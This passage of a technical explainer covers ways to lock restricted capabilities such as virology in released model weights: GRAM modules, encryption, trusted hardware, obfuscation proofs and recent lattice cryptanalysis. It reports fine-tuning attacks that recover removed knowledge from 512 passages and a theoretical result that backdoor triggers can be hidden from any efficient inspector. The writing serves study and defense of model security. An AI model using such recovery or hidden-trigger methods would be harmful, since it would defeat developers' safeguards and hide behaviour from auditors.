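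To calculate this, the team fitted a curve of the form *A*(*t* + *t*₀)^−α to the baseline's loss after *t* training steps, then found the step at which the curve reached the other model's loss. Because learning slows as training goes on, a model that scores 0.5 can have a loss only slightly above the baseline's. If α were 0.1, for example, its loss would be about 7% higher. The score measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks such as designing a virus or breaking into a server.

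In the main experiment, the models had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. Each subject added about 40 million tokens. Each module had 49 million weights. The team compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects, leaving out the unwanted text. The adapter method trains one model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains an adapter for each subject. MaxEnt takes a model trained on everything and tries to remove its knowledge of restricted subjects.

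Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.99 on virology, 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The published averages imply a virology score of about 0.69 with the virology module off, assuming each subject's score depends little on which other modules are on.

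Removing Lisp therefore worked very well, while removing cybersecurity had little effect by comparison. Restricted text leaking into GRAM's public part doesn't account for most of the remaining cybersecurity score. The adapter method scored 0.72 on cybersecurity with only its virology adapter attached, even though its frozen model had trained on none of the papers labelled as cybersecurity. General papers and code evidently teach a model much of what it needs to predict those papers. An encrypted cybersecurity module might therefore not protect much, even if it were impossible to decrypt.

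### Recovering the capability with 512 passages

The last column of the table shows the results of an attack in which the team fine-tuned on 512 passages from each removed subject, about 1.3% of the text used to train that subject's module. They made up to 200 passes through this sample and kept the best result.

The attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal. GRAM resisted it much better, but still recovered to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the filtered models, a gap larger than the reported uncertainty. This is close to the comparison needed to test a lock, which runs the same attack, with the same budget, on the public part and on a model that never saw the restricted text. By this measure, an attacker who starts from GRAM's public part has a small advantage over one who starts from a filtered model.

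The team repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text along with the model. They kept the virology module on and averaged the scores on the other three subjects. With those three modules removed, GRAM's score fell from 0.70 at the smallest size to 0.42 at the largest. After fine-tuning on the 512 passages, the smallest model scored 1.09, a complete recovery, while the largest scored 0.45, barely higher than before. Filtering also scored 0.45 after the attack at the largest size, so GRAM's leak had disappeared, though the team ran each method only once at that size.

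Part of this trend comes from the design of the attack. The attacker's data stayed at 512 passages while the training data grew a hundredfold. Those passages amount to more than a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker with more resources should recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model. They also point out that the scores are relative to a baseline that improves with size, and that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

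A sufficiently capable model might not need fine-tuning to recover restricted knowledge. A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that an attacker might have to give the model millions of tokens of virology, which a developer could watch for on its own servers. The developer can't monitor a downloaded model this way, so the only remaining obstacle is the extra processing.

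### Which module to encrypt

For an encrypted release, the adapter method has an advantage that isn't visible in the averages. Its public part is a model trained without the labelled restricted text, so it can serve as the reference model. The encryption proof then establishes the whole inequality from the game, and there is no remaining leak to measure. The developer still has to find out how good the reference model is and how easily an attacker can teach it the rest. GRAM could offer the same guarantee only if its public weights were never updated on restricted text, or on general text while a module was switched on.

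This advantage depends on accurate labels, which large collections of web text rarely have. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the adapter method trained its public part on the unlabelled restricted text as if it were general text. The adapter method and filtering both scored 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM scored 0.60, because it let every module learn from unlabelled text, and the relevant module absorbed most of the restricted material. After fine-tuning, GRAM rose to 0.76 and the adapter method to 0.86. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a predecessor of GRAM, also reports little leakage from restricted text that the labels had missed.

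GRAM also works better for a user with several keys. With all four modules on, it scored 0.95 on virology, while the adapter method dropped from 0.95 with one adapter to 0.78 with four.

No one has tested either method at the scale of a leading commercial model. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know how the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant would affect the separation. They suspect that no method can cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

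### After unlocking

Once an authorised user decrypts the module, they have its unencrypted weights. They can save them, attach them to other copies of the public part, or post them online. One of the 49-million-weight modules is easy to share, since it takes up about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The user can also pass on the key. The proof only covers people who have neither the key nor the decrypted weights, so the protection ends for everyone if one customer makes either public.

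Giving each customer a different key doesn't protect the decrypted weights, since every key unlocks the same ones. Wang and colleagues' scheme stops users from combining their keys to unlock a task that none of them may use, but it relies on other defences to prevent the theft of decrypted weights. A developer who relies on encryption alone therefore has to trust every keyholder to use the module responsibly and keep it secret indefinitely.

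### Trusted hardware

A developer can let people use a module without letting them copy it by decrypting it only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and shuts out even the machine's owner. The chip can sign a statement identifying the software running inside, and the developer's server releases the key only if that software is an approved version that never exports the weights. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a working service much like this, which runs a private adapter on a public base model inside Intel's version of such an environment. The service handles only one fixed adapter so far, and serving several owners from a shared base model remains future work.

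The slowdown from confidential computing has become modest, although the measurements vary. On Nvidia's H100 chips, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that a model produced 4–8% less text per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21% longer for answers from one model and 27–30% longer from another. For the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that throughput fell by 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

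With trusted hardware, the encryption proof still covers the file on its way to the chip, but after that the module's security depends on the chip and the approved software. No reduction to a mathematical problem shows that a chip will withstand physical attack by its owner. An authorised user can still collect the unlocked model's answers and fine-tune another model on them.

### Computing on encrypted data

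Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Current systems mostly use it to protect the user. The user encrypts a prompt, and a server runs the model on it without being able to read the prompt.

A locked model would need the reverse arrangement, with the module's weights encrypted and the user running the calculation. The answer would be encrypted too, and the key that decrypts it would also decrypt the module, so the developer would have to keep the key and decrypt every answer. The developer could then refuse or withdraw access, but if it has to be online for every answer, it could just as well keep the module on its own server.

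The computation is also very demanding. *Cachemir* (2026) reports experiments on models up to Llama-3-8B, using a data-centre graphics processor. At its settings, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and takes up as much as 29 megabytes, about 440 times the space of the same numbers at two bytes each. At that rate, one of GRAM's 98-megabyte modules would grow to about 43 gigabytes. Adding processors doesn't always help. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four because the connections between them were too slow.

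## Hiding a capability inside a program that still runs

Encryption protects a module only until an authorised user unlocks it, because that user then has the weights and can copy them. A developer might prefer to publish one program that contains both the public and the restricted function, checks the key itself and never exposes the restricted weights, even to people with a valid key. The developer can't encrypt the whole program, because everyone has to be able to run it. An attacker who can run a program can also read its instructions, stop it halfway and change it. The developer therefore has to rewrite the program so that it still works but reveals as little as possible about how it works, which cryptographers call obfuscation.

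Obfuscation without a proof has a poor record. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) describes a 2021 contest for practical methods. Attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

### Why no method can hide everything

Ideally, having the obfuscated program would be no more useful than being able to query it on somebody else's server. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, call this the virtual black-box property. An obfuscator *O* turns a program *C* into a program *O*(*C*) that computes the same function and isn't too much larger. It has the property if, for every efficient attacker *A*, there is an efficient simulator *S* such that

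> |Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*C*(size of *C*) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The attacker gets the obfuscated code, while the simulator can only query *C*, as denoted by the superscript. Each outputs a single bit, such as a guess about whether the program contains a certain secret, and ε is negligible. The definition limits the output to one bit because an attacker that could output anything could output *O*(*C*) itself, a complete working program, which a simulator usually can't build from queries.

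For a locked model, this property would make white-box access no more dangerous than black-box access. But Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves it for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that somebody who has a program can feed it to another program. Take two secret random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long, and two programs:

- *C* outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
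- *D* takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has both programs, however well obfuscated, can run *D* on *C* and get 1. If somebody replaces *C* with a program that always outputs zeros, *D* returns 0 (unless β is all zeros). So an attacker with the code can tell whether *C* is the real one. An attacker limited to queries would have to guess α or β, and the chance of guessing correctly is exponentially small. Barak and colleagues join *C* and *D* into a single program that no one can obfuscate, with an added input bit that selects between them.

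Logic circuits accept inputs of a fixed length, so the obfuscated *C* may be too long to give to *D* as input. In the full proof, *D* instead gives out α in encrypted form and performs single logic operations on encrypted bits. The attacker can then work through *C* gate by gate without seeing α, and *D* checks the final result. This version assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would itself provide such functions, so proving that efficient ones are impossible requires no assumption.

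The result extends to obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under common assumptions, it also covers shallow circuits made of threshold gates, which resemble simple neural networks. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample is somewhat contrived. It rules out a method that works for every program, but does not settle whether a particular language model could be hidden this well.

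### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof doesn't rule out. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, an indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, turns them into versions that no efficient observer can tell apart. Jain and colleagues give the example of a polynomial that one program computes as (*x* + *y*)^16 − (*x* − *y*)^16 and another computes by adding up the eight terms of its expanded form. Someone with the obfuscated program can compute the polynomial but can't tell which method the programmer used.

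This definition doesn't promise to hide any particular secret. If every program with a certain behaviour reveals the secret, the obfuscated one may reveal it too. But Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient iO is a "best-possible" obfuscator, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts. Roughly, any program of similar size with the same behaviour leaks everything the obfuscated one does.

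The first candidate constructions, from 2013 onwards, relied on new assumptions, and many of these turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction that needs only assumptions with a longer history. There were four. The same team later dropped one of them, Learning With Errors, and replaced another, about groups built from elliptic curves, with a similar one called Decision Linear. The later construction needs these three:

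- Learning Parity with Noise: take many random linear equations in a set of secret numbers, modulo a large prime, and add random errors to a small fraction of the answers. No efficient method can distinguish the answers from random numbers.
- A local pseudorandom generator: some function stretches *n* random bits into *n*^(1+τ) bits, for some τ above zero, that no efficient test can distinguish from random. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the input bits.
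- Decision Linear: in certain groups built from elliptic curves, take a public element *g* and secret random numbers *x*, *y*, *r* and *s*. Somebody who sees *g*^*x*, *g*^*y*, *g*^(*xr*) and *g*^(*ys*) can't efficiently distinguish *g*^(*r*+*s*) from a random element.

The construction needs strong versions of these assumptions, in which an efficient attacker's advantage is smaller than 2^(−λ^*c*) for some constant *c* above zero, rather than just negligible. A large quantum computer would break the construction because it could solve the elliptic-curve problem.

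### A locked program and its proof

An iO is strong enough to hide a restricted function behind a key. Let Public(*x*) and Restricted(*x*) be two networks written as circuits, where *x* is the prompt. Let *G* be a pseudorandom generator that turns λ random bits into 2λ bits that look random. The developer draws a random λ-bit key, computes *y* = *G*(key), and builds this program:

> Locked(*k*, *x*): if *G*(*k*) = *y*, output Restricted(*x*); otherwise output Public(*x*).

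The developer obfuscates the program with an iO and publishes the result. An outsider can run it with any *k* and will get the public answers.

The proof changes the release a little at a time and shows that an efficient attacker can't benefit from the difference:

1. Let *p*(real) be the attacker's chance of producing a system that scores at least *s* on the restricted task, starting from the real release.
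2. Replace *y* with 2λ truly random bits, and let *p*(random) be the attacker's chance now. If the two chances differed noticeably, anyone could use the attacker to break *G*. They would take a string that is either an output of *G* or random, build the locked program around it, obfuscate it, hand it to the attacker and grade the result. This step assumes that *G* is secure and that the attacker has no other information about the key. The chances differ by at most a negligible ε(*G*).
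3. Count the keys. There are 2^λ of them, so *G* has at most 2^λ different outputs, out of 2^(2λ) possible strings. A random *y* is one of those outputs with probability at most 2^−λ, or about 3 × 10^−39 when λ is 128. Otherwise no key passes the check, and the program can never reach the restricted branch. This step needs no assumption.
4. Compare the program with another one, Open(*k*, *x*), which ignores *k* and always outputs Public(*x*). The developer pads Open with idle instructions until it is the same size. When no key passes the check, the two programs give the same output on every input, so the iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. Let *p*(open) be the attacker's chance with the obfuscated Open. This step assumes that the iO is secure, and adds at most a negligible ε(iO).
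5. Open contains nothing from the restricted network. A second attacker who has only Public can write Open, obfuscate it and run the first attacker's method on the result, with the same chance of success, *p*(open).

Putting the steps together gives

> *p*(real) ≤ *p*(open) + ε(*G*) + ε(iO) + 2^−λ.

An ordinary password check, which stores a hash of the key, wouldn't fit this argument so easily. At least one key always passes such a check, so the locked program differs from Open on some inputs, and the definition of iO covers only programs that agree on every input. The generator avoids this problem because its outputs are a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. The real program has a working key, but nobody can efficiently tell it from a program that has none.

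### What this adds to encryption

Against outsiders, this bound is no better than the one for an encrypted module, since it also compares the release only with its public part. The second attacker in the proof also has to do much more computation, because they must obfuscate a whole network instead of encrypting one file. If that takes more computation than training a comparable model, the bound is of little use for attackers with realistic amounts of computation, unless the second attacker receives the public network already obfuscated.

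Hiding the capability this way may limit what people with a key can learn, because a valid key makes the program answer restricted questions without decrypting a file of weights. But the proof above doesn't show that the weights stay hidden from a keyholder, and the best-possible guarantee only limits the leak to what any similar program would reveal. Keyholders can still train another model on the answers or post their key online. The developer could give each customer a different key and build a separate check for each into the program, so that a posted key would identify its owner.

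The proof above relies on Locked and Open containing exactly the same public network. It would not work for a password-locked model obfuscated as it is, with both abilities spread over the same weights. The developer would then want to prove that the obfuscated model reveals no more than an obfuscated reference model, but an iO allows that comparison only between programs that agree on every possible input, and two separately trained networks practically never do.

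### Locks that release a message

Virtual black-box obfuscation is possible for some useful programs, including many that check passwords. In 2004 Ben Lynn, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai published the first positive results, on access control. In one of their systems, a user enters passwords to move from one state to the next and obtains secrets along the way. Their proofs treat a hash function as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is.

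In 2017, two groups removed that idealisation for a much larger class of programs. In *Lockable Obfuscation*, Goyal, Koppula and Waters obfuscate a program *P* together with a message and a secret lock value α. Anyone can run the result on an input *x*. It outputs the message if *P*(*x*) = α and rejects otherwise. Wichs and Zirdelis independently built nearly the same thing in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*.

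If α is random and the attacker has no information about it, the obfuscated program reveals nothing about *P* or the message except their sizes. More precisely, a simulator given only the sizes can produce a fake program that no efficient observer can tell from the real one. Programs of this kind reject nearly every input, so the simulator doesn't need to query the original. As the University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* explains, it can answer every query with 0 and almost certainly be right.

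The proof relies on Learning With Errors, the assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish many linear equations with small random errors from random ones. Goyal and colleagues need only the ordinary version of this assumption, whereas the iO of Jain and colleagues needs the strong version of its own assumptions. Many iO proofs need the strong version because they step through every possible input. The proof by Goyal and colleagues doesn't have to do this because the lock value is hidden.

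For a simple key, the lock does the same job as encryption. *P* outputs whatever the user types, α is the key, and the message is the module or a key that decrypts it. The method is more useful when access depends on a policy. In attribute-based encryption, each file has attributes, such as "virology, tier 3", and each user's key contains a rule for which attributes it opens. Most such schemes let everyone see the attributes. Goyal and colleagues hide them by encrypting a random α under the attributes and obfuscating a program that tries to decrypt it with the user's key. If the rule in the key fits the attributes, the program recovers α and releases the message. Otherwise, the user doesn't learn the attributes.

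Once the program releases its message, though, the user has all of it, as with a decrypted module. The program in the previous proof instead runs the restricted network without revealing it to the user.

The guarantee also depends on α appearing nowhere else. Both programs in the counterexample by Barak and colleagues are of this type. *C* compares its input with α and releases β, while *D* runs a program on α and compares the result with β. A developer can safely obfuscate either one alone, but releasing both is unsafe because each contains the other's lock value. Publishing several locked programs with related keys could create the same problem.

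### Learning and hidden triggers

Obfuscation also limits what inspectors can find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker plants a secret trigger in a function and a defender tries to catch it in use:

1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function *f* and a probability distribution over its inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
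3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses an altered function *f** that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f** with the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can see the function's complete description.

The trigger is random because, if the attacker could choose it, they could swap the original and altered functions, and no defence would work.

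As their main positive result, Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can approximate any function in it from random examples. The defender labels random inputs with the suspicious function, trains a new function on them, and checks whether the two agree on the input in question. If ε is one in a million, the defender can use about 200,000 examples at a time, with roughly an 80% chance that none of them is an altered input. In that case, the new function should give the original answer on the trigger, and the disagreement reveals the change. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer.

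Some functions, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input before giving an answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a rare trigger has to lie at the end of an unusually long series of tests, in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs seldom get that deep in the original tree, so the defender can run the tree once, count the tests and flag the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they use the way a function reaches its answer.

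If one-way functions and iO exist, neither approach works for all circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can ensure that every efficient defender does at most negligibly better than a coin toss. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key. To make the altered version, the attacker damages the key so that it gives no information about the answer on the trigger, and stores the wrong answer for that input. The proof compares both versions with an intermediate program that has the damaged key and the right answer. This program behaves exactly like the original, so iO ensures that an efficient defender can't tell the two apart. The defender also can't notice when the right answer is replaced with the wrong one, because either looks like a random bit to someone with only the damaged key.

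The same kind of proof can apply to a locked model, with its random key serving as the trigger. The developer has to protect the original restricted network as well as the customers' keys, because an outsider who steals that network doesn't need to unlock the obfuscated one. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the undamaged key could easily spot the trigger.

The defender and the outsider in these two problems have different information and goals. Christiano and colleagues give the defender the trigger, but an outsider doesn't have the key to a locked model. Training a new network on a locked model's public answers might produce a copy without the lock, but the copy wouldn't have the restricted capability either. So the positive result doesn't give outsiders a way to unlock the capability. The negative result is about hiding one changed bit from a defender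 who doesn't know the right answer. Somebody who sees a valid key in use can compare the answers with and without it, and will notice that the model is much better at virology with the key.

The theorem also doesn't show that a trained lock resists inspection. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

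### How far this is from a language model

Nobody can yet obfuscate anything close to a language model. Sahai told Communications of the ACM that the overhead of his team's construction was too high even to estimate in practice. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that in an older family of methods, the obfuscated version of a formula of size *s* grew like *s*^10.92, which later improvements reduced to *s*^5. Even at *s*^5, a formula of size 1,000 would become a program of size around 10^15, ignoring constants.

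The experiments so far have used tiny programs. In 2016 researchers obfuscated a program that outputs zero for every 80-bit input except one. According to Communications of the ACM, the obfuscated version needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run, and the techniques behind it are now considered insecure. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is working on a general method called Diamond iO. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about the project, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table would describe it completely.

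Even that program was incomplete. *Diamond iO*, Suegami's slides from a 2025 workshop, lists two shortcuts. The software encrypted a key stored in the circuit instead of the whole circuit, and its settings might have been less secure than assumed. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of that year.

The locked program in the proof above needs 128 input bits for the key. A prompt of 1,000 tokens adds around 17,000 more if the vocabulary has 131,000 entries. A network with eight billion weights does about eight billion multiplications for each token, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of logic gates, so the circuit needs trillions of gates per token.

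In the June 2026 revision of *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one formerly very slow step at least 2^118 times faster. Another step now takes nearly all the time, and they still call iO "far from practical". Their proof also relies on new assumptions about lattices. Boaz Barak is more hopeful about the long run. He told *Communications of the ACM* that other cryptographic tools had started out almost comically inefficient and then improved by some 20 orders of magnitude.

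A developer may be able to obfuscate only a small program instead of the whole network. In Sora and Enrico's *MachinaIO* project plan, the user runs the large computation under fully homomorphic encryption and produces a short proof that they ran it correctly. A small obfuscated program then checks the proof and decrypts the answer. For a locked model, the program could also check the user's key. The developer would then no longer have to stay online to decrypt every answer, which is the main obstacle to using homomorphic encryption as a lock.

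But the small program has to read the proof, and with current lattice-based methods a proof is more than 10 kilobytes, or about 80,000 bits. In June 2025 the team's software could handle only a few input bits. According to Suegami and Bottazzi's *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (2025), the pieces still missing include practical ways to prove that the encrypted computation was done correctly and to check that proof inside the obfuscated program.

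A fast prototype might also lack the security proof. According to Sora and Enrico, some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^*L*, where *L* is the number of input bits, to match the theory. They plan to ignore this until they develop a production application because, they say, smaller parameters don't immediately lead to a known attack.

### What users would lose

Even an efficient obfuscator would remove much of the reason to release weights. People download open models to fine-tune, compress and study them. Fine-tuning requires working out how each weight affects the model's errors, and an obfuscated program is meant to hide its weights. This would block the fine-tuning attack that unlocks password-locked models, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting the public part to its own records. Users could still train another model on the program's answers, but this is slower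 and loses some of the original's ability.

Outside researchers would have a similar problem, because they could test the program's answers but not examine its internal signals for flaws or hidden triggers. The negative result of Christiano and colleagues suggests that a malicious developer could hide a trigger from any efficient inspection. Users would have to trust the developer much as they trust a company that serves a model from its own machines, but the developer, unlike that company, couldn't watch for misuse or withdraw the model.

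The developer could avoid most of these losses by publishing the public weights and obfuscating only the program that contains the restricted network. The proof still holds because the second attacker already has the public network. People without a key would then have an ordinary open model and a file they can't use. Encryption would achieve the same result with almost no computation, so the only added benefit of obfuscation would be to make it harder for keyholders to copy the restricted weights.

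## How a proved guarantee can still fail

The proofs for the encrypted module and the obfuscated program guarantee that outsiders gain almost nothing from the release, but only if a certain problem is hard, the keys are long enough, the reasoning contains no mistake and the attacker does only what the definition covers. Each of these conditions has failed in some real system, often years after experts had accepted it.

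### Problems that turned out to be easier

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key. The secret is a route through an enormous network of elliptic curves. The public messages give the two ends of the route and show where it sends a few chosen points. An encryption scheme called SIKE used SIDH and came with a proof that breaking it was at least as hard as solving the SIDH problem. In early July 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, kept SIKE among its candidates for encryption that resists quantum computers. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had found a way to recover the secret route using the published information about those points. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE, meant to be about as strong as AES-128, in roughly an hour on one processor core.

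SIKE's security reduction was correct, but the problem it relied on turned out to be easy. Finding an isogeny between two elliptic curves still seems to be hard without the extra points, and schemes that don't publish such points weren't broken. SIDH, the key exchange underlying SIKE, needed the points to work, so its designers had to make the more specific assumption that finding the isogeny was hard even with the points published.

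A more recent failure concerns a simpler problem called 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of work had barely improved on it, so many computer scientists assumed that nobody could do substantially better. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. Claude discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

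Reductions spread this failure from one problem to many. Researchers had shown that a fast enough algorithm for deciding which links of a network belong to a triangle would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and the known reductions turn it into faster algorithms for the other problems.

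The algorithm builds on work by Arnold Schönhage and Don Coppersmith from 1981 and 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other components and failed. Castryck and Decru likewise relied on a theorem from 1997. Decades of failed attempts to solve a problem are therefore weaker evidence that it is hard than they seem, because the results needed to solve it may already be published.

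None of the locks described so far relies on 3SUM or shortest paths, but some proofs of work do. These are puzzles that force a computer to do a known amount of work. The new method weakens these puzzles only slightly in practice. For a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting the method's overheads.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

Learning With Errors (LWE) matters more for locked models, because lockable obfuscation relies on it. The plain version hides *n* secret numbers in noisy equations, each with its own random coefficients. With 1,024 unknowns, 1,024 equations need over a million coefficients. Ring-LWE draws only 1,024 coefficients for the first equation, then rotates them and changes some signs to get the others. Module-LWE arranges several blocks of equations made this way in a small grid. A block's size is its degree,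 and the number of blocks along one side of the grid is roughly the rank.

Two of NIST's standards for resisting attacks by quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with this structure. ML-KEM is based on a scheme called Kyber. According to Kyber's official security analysis, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice".

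On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack that does use the structure, in one of four papers reporting results found by an internal Claude model. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded from its title that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later, more cautious update. For a fixed rank, the attack takes *n*^O(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the degree. This quasi-polynomial time grows far more slowly than exponential time, but the number of steps also grows exponentially with a power of the rank.

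The standards keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank for more security, so the attack becomes much less effective as the security level goes up. Even 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't come close to breaking their smallest versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, similarly describes the attack as needing far more computation than earlier ones at the sizes in use, but expects somebody to improve it soon. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports.

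Homomorphic encryption is more exposed in principle, because the new attack scales best with degree and the usual schemes rely on Ring-LWE with a single block whose degree can be in the tens of thousands. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin as saying researchers "desperately need" alternatives for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

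### Whether plain Learning With Errors is affected

Anthropic's attack doesn't apply to plain LWE, which has no rotated blocks. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure.

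A failed attack by a strong AI model is useful evidence, but its weight depends on how much effort went into the attack. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each.

Other work from 2026 comes closer to plain LWE. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses this result to attack structured LWE and extends the attack to plain LWE. The derivation's basic bound covers secrets made of zeros and ones, and beats exponential time only when the errors lie in a very narrow range. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that solving random instances of plain LWE would give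 a quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. His proof needs errors on the order of √*n* or larger, which are outside that range. Smart's derivation also gives no practical size at which the attack would outperform existing ones.

*Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) gives another reason to avoid very small errors. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge showed in 2011 that errors well below √*n* make LWE easier to solve for an attacker with many equations.

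Researchers have also announced quantum attacks that would have applied to plain LWE. Yilei Chen published one in 2024, but others soon found a fatal mistake in its ninth step, according to Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024). In August 2026 Daniel Simon posted a draft algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem whose solution would also threaten lattice cryptography. The security company Keyfactor reports that about two weeks later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved that his argument can't give an efficient solution. Simon has since revised the draft, but their proof still holds.

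So none of these results refutes plain LWE with errors of the usual size, and the hardness assumption behind lockable obfuscation still stands. An encrypted module that uses AES doesn't need lattices. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a new attack on AES with some rounds of scrambling removed, but *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says the attack doesn't affect any system in production.

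The obfuscator of Jain and colleagues is more vulnerable, since one of its assumptions, about elliptic curves, would already fall to a large quantum computer. Elliptic curves may also face another threat. In early December the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography because of discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't published. Both companies say the discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The next day, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The obfuscator uses a different kind of curve, and it isn't clear whether the discoveries affect it.

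### Keys that are too short

An asymptotic guarantee describes how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the key. Concrete security is the amount of computation needed at the key size people use. A scheme can have an asymptotic guarantee and still be breakable at that size, or be secure at that size without an asymptotic guarantee.

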